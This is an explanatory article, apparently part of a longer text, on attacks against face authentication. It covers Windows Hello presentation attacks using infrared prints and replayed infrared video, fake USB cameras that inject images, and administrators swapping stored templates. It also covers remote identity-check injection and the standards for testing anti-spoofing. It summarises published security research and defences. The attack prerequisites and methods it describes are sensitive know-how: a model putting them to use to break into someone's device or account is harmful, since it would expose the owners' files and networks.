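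Anti-spoofing is mainly an obstacle for impersonators, because a login system can refuse them entry if it detects signs of a disguise. Someone trying to avoid recognition by a street camera loses nothing if the software discards their face as suspicious, unless the discarded image goes to a human.

At least one appearance-based attack was designed with these checks in mind. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe AT3D, an earlier method that computes the shape and surface of a three-dimensional piece, which the attacker prints and wears on the face. They say it gets better results against unknown models and can evade anti-spoofing as well as recognition, but requires specialised printing and a precise fit. The piece is neither as cheap nor as ordinary-looking as glasses, and is closer to the prosthetic that Gilmer and colleagues expected a serious impersonator to choose.

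## Showing a false face to Windows Hello

Researchers got past Windows Hello's anti-spoofing checks in 2017 and again in 2025. Both teams showed the camera a picture of the owner in a form that an infrared camera could record. Neither team used printed eyeglass frames or any other pattern designed to confuse the recognition model.

### How the login works

Microsoft launched face login with Windows 10 in 2015. A supported laptop typically has a near-infrared lamp, a near-infrared camera and a colour camera. Until April 2025, the default setting relied on the infrared camera alone. Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) report in *Red Bleed* that login still worked when they covered the colour camera. It also worked when they covered the built-in lamp, as long as another near-infrared source lit the face, so a thief can replace the laptop's own light.

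Windows Hello follows the usual recognition sequence, from finding the face to comparing it with a template. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, the software checks that the person is facing the device to within 15 degrees, then takes thousands of samples around the eyes, nose, mouth and other landmarks. In its simplest form, the resulting numerical record is a histogram of light and dark around particular points. Each additional enrolled person gives a stranger another chance of a match, so the software raises the matching threshold as more people enrol.

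The templates stay on the device in an encrypted database, and Microsoft does not store the images. One owner can have several templates, for example one with glasses and one without.

Microsoft chose near-infrared after its experience with Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox 360 games console. Kinect relied on room light, so its images were inconsistent. A laptop with its own infrared lamp records much the same picture in a dark lecture room as beside a window. Microsoft also claimed a security benefit, because a face in an ordinary photograph or on a liquid-crystal screen doesn't show up in infrared. This does stop the easiest attack, which is to hold up a phone showing the owner's portrait. When Hu and colleagues pointed an infrared camera at an ordinary screen, the picture came out completely black.

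Manufacturers must also build anti-spoofing measures into face-login cameras, according to Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business*. A stricter option, enhanced anti-spoofing, uses the infrared and colour cameras together. It is off unless someone turns it on. Tenable's *Configure enhanced anti-spoofing*, which reproduces Microsoft's policy text, warns administrators that enabling it disables face login on every machine whose hardware doesn't support it. Hu and colleagues add that it makes login slower and less reliable in poor light, and that users can no longer keep a privacy shutter closed over the colour camera. (Enhanced Sign-in Security, despite the similar name, is a separate feature that protects the data behind the camera.)

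If face login fails, the user can enter a PIN. Windows Central's *Microsoft is streamlining Windows 11's sign-in experience* says that face login times out after too many failures, but gives no number. Hu and colleagues report that each failed attempt also raises the threshold. Clubic's *Windows 11 : Microsoft corrige enfin cette petite absurdité de Windows Hello* notes that Windows sometimes requires the PIN before it will accept a face, for example after a restart. A thief therefore has a better chance with a locked laptop that is still running than with one that is switched off.

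The limits on PIN guesses are better documented. By default, the laptop's security chip allows 32 errors and then one more guess every ten minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Windows Hello*. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 69 days. In 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin opened up laptops, defeated the chip's error counter and cut the estimated time to 40 hours, so a thief with the right equipment may not need to fool the face login.

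### Why the stolen device is an unconstrained case

Gilmer and colleagues consider a thief trying to unlock a stolen iPhone X, which records the depth of a face as well as its brightness. Nobody is watching, and the thief has no original image to preserve and no payload to deliver, so the thief can present anything that the phone accepts. When Gilmer and colleagues wrote, researchers had already claimed to have unlocked the phone with a painted mask.

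The same reasoning applies to a stolen laptop, where the thief controls everything in front of the lens. Controlling the background does little to help the thief get recognized, but it lets the thief fill the camera's whole view with a single object and ignore how the edges look to a bystander.

The thief needs to know what the owner looks like in near-infrared, because the sensor still has to record a convincing face. The usual terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows about the model, so they don't cover this knowledge of the victim. A thief with the right recording can succeed without knowing how Windows Hello works, and even the complete model may be of no use without a picture of the owner to show the camera.

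### The infrared print of 2017

In 2017, the German security-testing company SySS got past Windows Hello by modifying a frontal near-infrared photograph of the owner, printing it on paper and holding it up to the camera. Sophos, a security company, explained that the result depended on the version of Windows 10, whether enhanced anti-spoofing was on, and whether the camera supported it.

With the default setting, the print worked on every version that SySS tested. With enhanced anti-spoofing on, some versions still accepted a differently modified print, although the attack was less reliable, according to the SySS advisory quoted in *Windows 10 Hello facial recognition feature can be spoofed with photos* (Paganini, 2017).

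The configurations that resisted the print met four conditions at once:

- The computer ran version 1703 or 1709 of Windows 10, both from 2017.
- Its camera supported enhanced anti-spoofing.
- Someone had turned the option on.
- The owner had enrolled again after the update.

Microsoft's Surface Pro 4 could meet all of these conditions, but a USB camera that SySS used with a Dell laptop could not, because it supported only the default setting. The last condition, enrolling again, was the easiest to miss, since an owner who had installed the update and changed the setting might reasonably have thought that was enough. It also suggests that the old template was part of the weakness, which a software update alone would not have fixed.

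Sophos judged the practical risk small because the attacker needed a frontal infrared picture of the owner. Everything else the attacker needed came with the stolen laptop or from an office printer.

Hu and colleagues report in Red Bleed that a single near-infrared photograph, shown on a display, no longer reliably unlocked a laptop running Windows Hello. Judging only from the system's behaviour, they think Microsoft had responded to earlier attacks by checking how the image changes over time.

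### Red Bleed

Hu and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, replaced the print with video, shown on a near-infrared display that they built for less than 400 US dollars. In their threat model, the attacker has direct physical access to the target device and a recorded or forged near-infrared video of an enrolled user, but doesn't need to know anything about the recognition model. The target uses only infrared sensors, so that it works in the dark, and has no depth sensing. They also state in the threat model that such a design assumes that no display can show an infrared picture.

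For the main experiment, 22 volunteers from seven countries, ranging in age from their twenties to their sixties, enrolled their real faces on a laptop running Windows 11 in its default setting. The team recorded a few seconds of infrared video of each person and played it in a loop to three camera modules, from Dell, HP and Lenovo. The team tried 20 times per person on each module, and all 1,320 attempts unlocked the laptop.

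The team then tried to do without the infrared video. They trained a generative model to convert colour images of a person into near-infrared ones, and joined the results into a video. They tested this only on the HP module.

| Shown on the display | Enhanced anti-spoofing | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared video of the victim, three modules | Off | 100% |
| Video generated with nine matched image pairs, HP module | Off | 97.73% |
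| Video generated with one matched image pair, HP module | Off | 61.25% |
| Single infrared photograph | Off | Not effective |
| The team's video attack | On | Failed |

Hu and colleagues give the second figure as 97.93 per cent in their text and 97.73 per cent in their results table. The lower figure matches the ten failures they report, because 430 successes in 440 attempts is 97.73 per cent. All ten failures involved one volunteer, a white American, whose generated video worked in only 10 of 20 attempts. The team suspects a bias in the training images, almost all of which showed people from Asia. The one-pair figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 440, so that test probably included fewer people or attempts.

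Replayed video succeeded with all 22 volunteers, which is strong evidence that the default setting had no working defence against it. The attack may not work on everyone, because the result is also consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a method that fails for about one person in eight. All the volunteers had also cooperated with the recording. Picture quality mattered too, as a lower-resolution recording unlocked the Lenovo module in only 55 per cent of attempts in an earlier trial with one volunteer.

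### Getting an infrared picture of the victim

The recording is the hardest thing for the Red Bleed attacker to obtain. Two or three seconds are enough, but they have to show the victim's face from the front under good near-infrared light. A thief who steals a laptop in a café doesn't have such a recording and can't make one afterwards.

A colleague or flatmate is better placed to record the video, because they may sit opposite the victim every day and the victim can't see near-infrared light. Hu and colleagues mention that the attacker could use a face-login camera or any other near-infrared camera. They concede that a good frontal video is hard to get without the victim noticing.

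The generated video only partly solves this problem. It was meant to rely on colour pictures, which for most people are easy to find on social media or capture from a video call. But to produce a video that worked, the model needed at least one matched pair, a colour image and an infrared image of the same victim, so the attacker still has to photograph the victim in infrared once. One still image is easier to get than a few seconds of video, but using the generated video lowers the success rate by more than a third.

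Without a matched pair, the model overfitted its training set and generalised badly to new faces. The public collection of infrared faces that the team used covered only 725 people, whereas developers train face-recognition models on millions of images. Several other kinds of generative model also failed to produce a usable face. Hu and colleagues expect that a larger collection would remove the need for a matched pair. If they are right, anyone with a stolen laptop and the owner's public photographs could attempt the attack on an unprotected system, though they did not demonstrate this in their experiments.

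### The patch and its label

Hu and colleagues reported the attack to Microsoft, Dell, HP and Lenovo on 25 September 2024. The three laptop makers left the fix to Microsoft, which planned it for June 2025 but released it early, on 8 April. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-26644 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws.

MITRE's catalogue entry, *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), lists affected versions of Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server. The list includes Windows 11 version 24H2, although *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) names only earlier versions. Microsoft supplied the entry, so an administrator should probably go by that list. The severity score is 5.1 out of 10, or medium, partly because the attacker has to be at the machine and the attack is complex. The score also includes nothing for loss of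 confidentiality, which is odd for a flaw that lets a stranger log in as the owner and read their files. On the day of publication, the US government's cybersecurity agency recorded no exploitation.

Microsoft attributed the flaw to "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations", but Hu and colleagues computed no perturbation against the recognition model. The replay attack shows the camera a recording of the victim. For the generated video, they trained their own model to imitate the victim's infrared appearance, without access to the model inside Windows Hello.

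The recognition model also gave the right answer, in a sense, because the face on the display was the owner's. The system failed to check properly that a live person was present. The video is still an adversarial example in the broad sense, but min-max training against small perturbations would not have stopped it, since a model that resisted perturbations perfectly should still recognise a faithful picture of the owner. This catalogue entry therefore does not belong in a count of how often perturbation attacks affect real products.

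### Login in the dark

Microsoft solved the problem by also using the colour camera. Since the April 2025 update, face login "requires color cameras to see a visible face when signing in", according to the release note quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark*. Infrared lamps don't help colour cameras, so owners could no longer log in with their face in a dark room. Being able to do so had been one of the main reasons for using near-infrared.

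The change requires the attacker to control two images at once, taken from different positions and in different kinds of light. Before April 2025, the colour image didn't matter, and a false USB camera had also exploited this weakness, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reported in 2021. How much harder the attack is now depends on whether the colour image must match the owner or only contain a face, and the sentence Thurrott quotes doesn't make this clear. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier attack, Hua-pi, that combined colour, infrared and depth cues to get past the anti-spoofing of a face-login system. It used printed infrared photographs, which they say would not fool Windows Hello. Fooling several sensors together is therefore difficult but possible in principle.

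Some users found that they could restore login in the dark by disabling the colour camera in the Windows settings. This presumably makes the laptop vulnerable to Red Bleed again, because login again relies on the infrared camera alone. A thief at the lock screen can't change this setting, but may benefit if the owner already has. Machines without a network connection can also remain vulnerable, because they often receive updates late or never, and the attack doesn't need a connection.

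The requirement for a visible face was still in force in late 2026, according to Clubic. Microsoft has tried to soften its effect with an option that temporarily brightens the screen to light the face when the infrared camera finds one but the colour camera lacks light. Microsoft introduced this option to testers in October 2026 and withdrew it after their first reactions. It returned on 19 November in an optional update for Windows 11 versions 25H2 and 26H2, with the general release scheduled for 8 December, as Tom's Guide's *Windows 11 : votre PC reçoit sa dernière grosse mise à jour* reports. Users have to turn it on. Infrared alone is therefore no longer enough on an updated laptop in its normal configuration, even in the dark.

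### Weak enrolment

The colour camera doesn't help if the template is poor. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, commissioned an analysis of Windows Hello for Business, the version for organisations, and published it in July 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics* describes two tests on a 2021 edition of Windows 10. In one, the researchers enrolled a mask instead of a real face and then logged in with a second mask of the same person. In the other, someone enrolled while wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and another person wearing the same items logged in.

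These attacks require influence over enrolment, which a thief doesn't have. They matter more on a shared computer, where a dishonest colleague could enrol a mask, or when the owner enrolled with their face covered against the cold. Microsoft had already advised people not to enrol while wearing a face covering, because someone else in a similar one might be able to unlock the device. According to ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«*, the BSI also recommends enrolling only one person per device, so that users can't take over one another's identities.

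### How likely a stranger is to get in by chance

A thief with no picture of the owner can still try their own face. Microsoft puts the false accept rate, the probability that Windows Hello accepts a random stranger, at less than 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000. If $p$ is this rate and $n$ is the number of independent attempts, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

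With $p = 0.00001$, five attempts give a probability of about 0.005 per cent, and 100 attempts about 0.1 per cent. Reaching a 50 per cent chance would take about 69,300 attempts. Microsoft says a login takes under two seconds, so that many attempts would take up to 38 hours without a break, if Windows allowed them.

Even these figures overstate a lone thief's chances, because the formula assumes independent attempts. A face that doesn't match the owner's on the first attempt will probably not match on the second either, so in practice $n$ is closer to the number of different people who try. A gang of ten would have about a 0.01 per cent chance. The rate for random strangers is a poor guide for someone who resembles the owner, such as a sibling.

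In Red Bleed, a presentation attack using replayed video worked on every attempt. For the video generated from a single matched pair, the same formula with $p = 0.6125$ gives a 61 per cent chance of success in one attempt, 85 per cent within two and 94 per cent within three. The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful here as well, because the average may combine victims for whom the video nearly always works with others for whom it rarely does. But the attacker needs only a few attempts, so a limit on attempts that makes guessing hopeless offers little protection against a good false face.

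### How laboratories measure anti-spoofing

Because the false accept rate doesn't cover false faces, anti-spoofing needs measures of its own. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines them. It groups attacks into species, each consisting of attacks made in the same way, such as paper prints or silicone masks. For each species $s$, the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks that the anti-spoofing check wrongly classifies as genuine:

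$$\text{APCER}_s = \frac{\text{attacks of species } s \text{ classified as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of species } s}$$

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures the opposite error, the share of genuine presentations that the check classifies as attacks. A tester needs to report both rates, because a check that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero.

Averaging across species would hide serious weaknesses. If a camera rejects all of 500 paper prints but accepts all of ten infrared videos, its average error is only about 2 per cent, but an attacker would choose the video. The standard therefore keeps the species separate, and the overall result for attackers with a given level of skill and resources is the rate for the worst species.

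APCER applies only to the anti-spoofing check. A false face also has to match the template, so the standard has another measure for complete systems, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of impersonation attempts of one species that end in acceptance. An outsider testing Windows Hello can see only whether the laptop unlocks, so the percentages in Red Bleed are closest to this measure. In these terms, replayed infrared video had an IAPAR of 100 per cent in the default setting, though Hu and colleagues did not present their experiment as a test under the standard.

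Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements* sets a maximum rate for falsely accepting strangers and a minimum rate for correctly accepting the owner, but no limit on how often a spoofed face may be accepted. Elsewhere, Microsoft allows the system to reject the owner less than 5 per cent of the time without anti-spoofing and less than 10 per cent with it. Anti-spoofing may therefore add up to about one refusal of the owner in every 20 logins.

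Suppose anti-spoofing raises ordinary errors by 5 percentage points and stops an attack that would otherwise always succeed. By Goodfellow's break-even formula, it reduces total error only if attacks make up more than $0.05/(0.05 + 1)$, or about 4.8 per cent, of all attempts. Hardly any laptop faces that many, but total error is a poor guide here because it counts a rejected owner, who only has to type a PIN, the same as a successful attack.

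A low acceptance rate is also much harder to verify for attacks than for strangers. Microsoft calculates that confirming a false accept rate of 0.001 per cent at 96 per cent confidence takes 2.5 million comparisons. About 2,237 face samples are enough, because the tester can compare each sample with all the others. The tester can't produce attack attempts this way, because someone has to present each attack to a real camera. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system accepts fewer than 0.001 per cent of attacks of one species, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes. The result would still cover only that species, and a tester who believed that no display could emit a near-infrared picture would have had no reason to test displays.

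## Feeding in false data behind the camera

The Red Bleed display had to emit near-infrared light that a genuine camera would record as a living face. An injection attack avoids this and every other physical limit on the face, the light and the background.

To feed in false data behind the camera, an attacker needs access to the device or its software. A laptop thief can plug something into the machine, a dishonest technician may have administrator's rights over it, and anyone who proves their identity to a bank with their own phone owns the camera.

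### A false camera at the USB port

Windows Hello accepts external cameras as well as built-in ones. In 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk found that it did not verify them adequately (Tsarfati, 2023, *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*). A computer identifies a newly connected USB device from a description that the device supplies. The USB specification gives the computer no way to check this description, so any device can present itself as any other.

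This matters less for a keyboard, because a thief who plugs one in still has to know the password. But a face is not a secret, so anyone who has a suitable picture of the owner and can deliver it as camera data has everything the login requires.

The team connected a custom device that imitated a camera compatible with Windows Hello and sent stored images instead of live ones. In one test, the infrared stream showed the enrolled person while the colour stream showed the cartoon character SpongeBob. Windows Hello let the team in because it used only the infrared images.

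The team then found that they needed just two infrared frames, one of the victim and one completely black. The frame of the victim did not work alone. Tsarfati suspected that an anti-spoofing check required a difference between successive frames, but the team did not investigate further. If he was right, the check tested only whether the picture changed. A check for the slight movements of a living face would have rejected the black frame.

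CyberArk tested the attack on Windows Hello for Business, but the consumer version uses the same mechanism. The company had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its laboratory. It warned that other login systems that accept external USB cameras could have the same weakness, but it did not test any.

The attacker still needed an infrared picture of the victim. Tsarfati thought that a motivated attacker could take one in passing or even from across a street, but that converting an ordinary colour photograph would be extremely difficult. Four years later, Red Bleed's generated videos partly achieved this conversion, but still required at least one infrared image of the victim. The false camera attack of 2021 therefore required about as little knowledge of the victim's face as the weaker version of Red Bleed, and appears to have been more reliable. However, Tsarfati doesn't give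 a success rate or say how many people's faces the team tried.

### Microsoft's fix and its limits

CyberArk reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2021-34466, on 23 March 2021, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 July. The accompanying notice, Microsoft's *KB5005478*, gives four prerequisites for the attack:

- The owner has already enrolled in face login.
- The attacker has the owner's device in their possession.
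- The attacker has digital copies of infrared images of the owner.
- The attacker has made a USB camera that mimics a legitimate one, and uses it to send those images to the device.

Everyone who relies on face login meets the first condition, and an attacker can meet the second by stealing the laptop. The infrared images are harder to obtain, for the same reasons that limit Red Bleed, and they are specific to one victim. The false camera takes technical skill to make, but before the fix an attacker could presumably have reused it by loading each new victim's images. Microsoft also points out that nobody can carry out the attack remotely.

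The update restricts face login to trusted cameras. People who enrolled before installing it have to enter their PIN once. For people who enrol afterwards, Windows trusts the camera they enrol with. An optional setting blocks all external cameras from face login but leaves them available for video calls.

Tsarfati objected that the fix was partial. In an addendum of 4 August 2021, he wrote that an attacker could still get in by duplicating an external camera the computer already trusted, because of how Windows establishes trust. He argued that the computer should verify a biometric device's integrity before relying on it. He presented the remaining weakness as CyberArk's assessment at the time, so it is less certain than the original finding.

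Even if he was right, the fix greatly reduced the number of people at risk. An owner who has only used the built-in camera has no trusted external camera for the thief to copy, and Microsoft tells such owners that they don't need the optional setting. An owner who logs in at a desk with an external webcam does have a trusted one, but a thief who takes only the laptop would have to find out which camera it is. The owner can remove this risk by blocking external cameras, but then needs another way to log in when the laptop is closed on the desk.

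ERNW, a German security company, lists the attack as mitigated in *Past and Present Attacks* (2025), its overview of research on Windows Hello for Business. It credits the optional setting and does not mention the restriction to trusted cameras. This gives the wrong impression of who is protected, because the restriction comes with the update, while the setting helps only where someone has turned it on.

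Since April 2025, the face has also had to be visible in the colour image. This probably does little to stop an attacker with a false camera, because the same device supplies both streams and colour portraits of most people are easy to find.

### Replacing the stored face

An administrator of the machine doesn't need to send it a false image. Baptiste David and Tillmann Oßwald of ERNW showed this in 2025 in research for the BSI, the German agency that also commissioned the tests with masks and scarves.

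Windows Hello for Business first identifies the person in front of the laptop's camera. A successful match unlocks a cryptographic key, which the laptop uses to log the person in to the company's network. The security chip protects the key but not the face match that unlocks it. According to Biometric Update's account of the BSI's report, an attacker may not need to extract the key if they can make Windows accept their own face as an authorised user's.

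Windows makes this decision with a database in which each record links an encrypted template to a user account. *The Face Swap* (David and Oßwald, 2025) explains why the encryption can't keep out an administrator. Logging in with a face doesn't give the computer a new secret from which to derive a key, as typing a password does. The computer has to open the database before it can identify the person at the camera, so everything it needs to do so must already be on the computer, where an administrator can get at it. An administrator who can open the database can also recalculate the checksum that is supposed to reveal changes to it.

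In the first demonstration, a local administrator and a user with an account on the company's network had both enrolled on one machine. The researchers swapped the account identifiers in their two records. Each person's face then opened the other's account.

Researchers presented a further attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. As Oßwald describes in *Faceplant* (2025), the attacker enrols their own face on any computer, then puts the resulting template in the victim's record on the target machine. The attacker doesn't need an enrolled account there. According to TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello at Black Hat*, one researcher did this on stage with a colleague's computer, which accepted his face moments later.

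The camera records the real scene and every image is genuine, so this is not strictly an injection attack. The anti-spoofing check correctly detects a live person, and the recognition model correctly matches the face to the template. A more accurate model or an additional camera would therefore not stop the attack. The attacker also doesn't need a picture of the victim, in infrared or otherwise, which is the hardest thing to obtain for both Red Bleed and the false camera.

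### What an administrator gains

An administrator can already install software on the machine, change its settings and read most of its files. Logging in as someone else is still useful, according to David and Oßwald's conference slides from June 2025, because the victim's account is valid beyond the machine. A user's account on the company's network, or domain, gives access to whatever that user is allowed to reach on other computers and servers. In the worst case, the victim is a domain administrator, and the attacker goes from controlling one laptop to controlling the network. The attacker can also decrypt the templates of everyone enrolled on the machine.

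The attack works only on people who have enrolled on that machine, so the worst case requires a computer on which a domain administrator has set up face login. The BSI's advice to enrol only one person per device doesn't fully protect a sole user if someone else gains administrative control of the laptop. The last step takes place in front of the camera, so an intruder who controls the machine only remotely would need someone there.

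A stronger reason to doubt how much the attack adds is that in 2025, template replacement gave a local administrator a second way into accounts they could already reach. ERNW's own overview describes research by Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn, who showed at DEF CON in 2024 that Windows did not securely encrypt the data guarding users' login certificates. A local administrator could use this flaw to authenticate as any enrolled user without involving the camera. A company that fixed only one of the two problems would therefore achieve little.

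David and Oßwald reported their discovery to Microsoft but did not expect a fix, since Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved and already offered a more secure mode. Biometric Update mentioned the security chip as a possible place to store templates. The researchers had considered this but thought it would bring no significant benefit. The chip has little memory, and more importantly, the computer would still have to retrieve the templates without supplying a secret, so an administrator could retrieve them too. Encrypting the templates with a key held in the chip would solve the memory problem but not the access problem.

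In their view, the only real solution would be to derive the key from the user's face itself. Researchers have worked on such systems, called biometric cryptosystems, but Microsoft would have to redesign much of Windows Hello to use one. A PIN already works this way, because the user supplies it from outside the computer. This explains why a long PIN can protect a user better than biometrics used without the more secure mode, a BSI conclusion that Clubic's *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* calls unexpected.

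The PIN's length matters. The Berlin researchers who defeated the security chip's error counter put the time to crack a four-digit PIN at 40 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of possible PINs, a six-digit PIN would take about 167 days.

ERNW's full analysis for the BSI is 170 pages long, according to Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). Like the tests with masks, it covers a 2021 edition of Windows 10, so details may differ on newer machines. According to ap Verlag, the BSI also recommends encrypting the disk. This helps against a thief who removes the drive to read its files, but not against an administrator of the running system.

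### Isolating the camera and the templates

Microsoft's more secure mode is called Enhanced Sign-in Security, or ESS. It relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath Windows and can keep parts of the memory out of its reach. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes how this protects a face login from the camera onwards:

1. The hypervisor reserves areas of memory that only isolated processes can access.
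2. The camera writes its images directly into this memory.
3. The matching software runs there too, separately from the rest of Windows.
4. The isolated software creates the templates and encrypts them with keys that nothing outside can use, before storing them on the disk.
5. After a match, it tells the security chip over a secure channel to release the user's login keys.

A Windows administrator can't access the isolated part and so can't replace a template in it. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reports that ESS blocks ERNW's attack. Microsoft says that ESS also protects against the false camera of 2021. That protection comes from ESS not supporting external cameras.

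External fingerprint readers can work with ESS. The manufacturer builds a certificate into each supported reader, and Windows checks the certificate before accepting the reader's results. Tsarfati had wanted this kind of verification for cameras.

ESS protects the data stream, the matching and the templates, but it can't control what is in front of the camera. If someone holds a near-infrared display up to the built-in camera, the protected memory receives a picture of that display, and the anti-spoofing checks have to recognise it. A company that wants to stop both Red Bleed and ERNW's attack therefore needs the colour-camera requirement of April 2025 as well as ESS.

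Many computers can't use ESS because it requires certain chipsets, an infrared camera whose firmware supports ESS, and further preparation by the manufacturer. In June 2025, ERNW pointed out that new ThinkPad laptops with AMD processors lacked it. Oßwald also told The Register, a technology news site, that computers without Intel chips may not have a secure camera. However, the processor's brand is only a rough guide. Microsoft enables ESS by default on all Copilot+ PCs, its category of computers built to run AI models, and some of these have non-Intel chips. A few Copilot+ PCs still have no built-in sensor that works with ESS.

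A computer with the right hardware may also have ESS switched off. Since an update to Windows 11 version 22H2, users have been able to disable it to log in with an external camera. If several people share a device, the weakest Windows Hello configuration among them applies to the whole machine. An administrator can upgrade it, but then everyone has to enrol again.

Some organisations make ESS mandatory. The University of Michigan enforces it on all the computers it manages, according to its *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello*, even though this prevents staff from logging in with an external webcam. The restriction matters little on a laptop with a good built-in camera, but more on a desktop computer, which may not have a camera at all.

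### When the applicant owns the camera

ESS works because a laptop's manufacturer and owner both want to keep attackers away from its camera data. In a remote identity check, the attacker may be the device's owner. A bank or public agency asks a new applicant to photograph an identity document and record their face, usually with their own phone. The bank or agency receives image data over the internet and has to infer what produced it, because it can't inspect the phone, choose its camera or prevent its owner from changing the software.

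Full control over the image is therefore a realistic assumption here. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who alters a digital image and submits it electronically. Their examples are social media uploads and the electronic know-your-customer checks that banks use to verify customers' identities. In both cases, the images come from devices that the operator doesn't control. They don't test objects worn in front of a camera.

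Small perturbations are more useful to an attacker who can bypass the camera. In the 2016 glasses experiment, changes spread over the whole face were too faint to survive printing. An applicant who submits a file doesn't print anything, so a pattern too faint to work in front of a laptop camera can reach the model intact.

Adversarial changes to an image fed in behind the camera may still not survive the operator's own processing. Shapira and colleagues found that JPEG compression and similar filters markedly reduced the success of DiffPrivate, a recent attack meant to work through visible edits to a face. They concluded that much of the attack's effect came from imperceptible changes to pixels, which such filters remove. A service that compresses every incoming picture therefore gains some protection against faint patterns with almost no extra work, although an attacker who knows about the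 compression can try to allow for it.

A fraudster who has a good video of the victim can inject it without a perturbation, as CyberArk did with a real infrared picture. A perturbation is useful when a human reviewer has to see one person in the image while the model matches it to another person or to nobody on record. For example, a customer a bank has banned could try to open a new account with a picture that still resembles them but no longer matches the bank's records.

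Shapira and colleagues developed an attack for this second purpose, dodging, which makes visible but natural-looking edits such as slight ageing or a change of pose. The attacker begins with a photograph of their own face and finds the code $l$ from which an image generator $G$ can reproduce it. They then look for a small change $\delta$ to that code:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \beta}\; \text{sim}\big(F(C(G(l + \delta))),\; F(C(x_e))\big)$$

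Here $x_e$ is the enrolled image of the same person, $C$ crops and aligns a face, $F$ converts it into a list of numbers and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two such lists are. The attack minimises this similarity. The budget $\beta$ limits the size of the change, as in the standard small-perturbation problem, but it applies to the generator's code instead of the pixels. A slightly turned head may be a small change to the code even though it alters thousands of pixels. For an attacker who has to satisfy a human reviewer, a limit on the code is therefore a better fit than a limit on each pixel.

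The team built the attack mainly to train defences, and it runs about 9.5 times as fast as DiffPrivate. They retrained face-recognition models on ordinary photographs, edited faces, and edited faces with added pixel noise. Compared with undefended models, this raised accuracy under their own attack by up to 28.6 per cent, while defences designed for other attacks raised it by at most 6 per cent. Against DiffPrivate, which they had not used in training, the gain reached 46.3 per cent. These figures are maximums, and the gains varied with the setting.

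These figures are more relevant to a banned customer than to an identity thief, who needs to impersonate someone. Shapira and colleagues concentrate on attackers with white-box access, which a bank would be unlikely to give applicants, but they also consider attackers who prepare the image on a substitute model.

Shapira and colleagues regard detecting images that software has generated or edited as a useful additional layer, but give several reasons for not relying on it. Detectors often fail on images from unfamiliar generators, and an attacker with full knowledge of a detector can evade it. Many honest people use beauty filters, so rejecting every edited image would turn away legitimate users. Detectors also don't identify whose face an image shows, which is what the operator mainly needs to know.

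### Testing for injection

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has written a specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing systems against injection. CEN approved the first edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), on 13 October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. A newer edition is now in force, and the Swedish standards body SIS sells it as *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026).

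The specification distinguishes between an injection attack instrument, which is the false data itself, such as a deepfake video, and an injection attack method, which is the route by which it enters the system. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, gives the minimum number of each for the three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Instruments tested | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | None; a statement that the system meets minimum technical requirements is enough | None |
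| 2, substantial | 10 | 2 |
| 3, high | 15 | 3 |

A system can therefore comply at level 1 without being tested against any attacks. At levels that involve testing, the number of variants tested is more informative than the level's name. If a laboratory tries each of 15 instruments once by each of three methods and the system blocks all 45 attempts, the result rules out only a success rate above about 6.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and even that assumes that real attacks resemble those in the test.

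Laboratories must also test with genuine users. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* notes that presentation attacks are outside the specification's scope because ISO/IEC 30107 already covers them. Showing that a service can resist both a mask and a false video stream therefore requires two evaluations. CEN also excludes evaluating cryptographic components and any attack that does not target the incoming biometric data, so passing would not show whether an administrator could replace a stored template.

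iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that, in independent testing, the company's remote face check blocked every injection attempt over 40 days and falsely rejected 1.3 per cent of genuine users. It also reports that the product reached the high level of CEN/TS 18099 and Level 4 in the scheme of Ingenium, a testing laboratory. The company has an obvious interest in presenting the results well, and the number of days is a poor measure of the evidence, because confidence in a perfect score depends on the number and variety of attempts. At the same rejection rate, a service with a million genuine applicants would turn away about 13,000 of them at the first attempt, and would need to offer them another way to prove their identity that was no easier to cheat.

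The US digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, now refer to CEN/TS 18099, according to iProov. This gives American agencies and their suppliers a common method for comparing products that companies had previously tested in their own ways. But the reference alone does not require a service to reach a particular level, so buyers still have to ask which level a product passed and which attacks the laboratory used.

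## Printed patterns that hide a person from a detector

A pedestrian filmed by a surveillance camera can change only what they wear or carry, while an applicant who submits a picture from their own phone can change every pixel of it. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether a printed pattern on a board or a piece of clothing can hide someone from a person detector.

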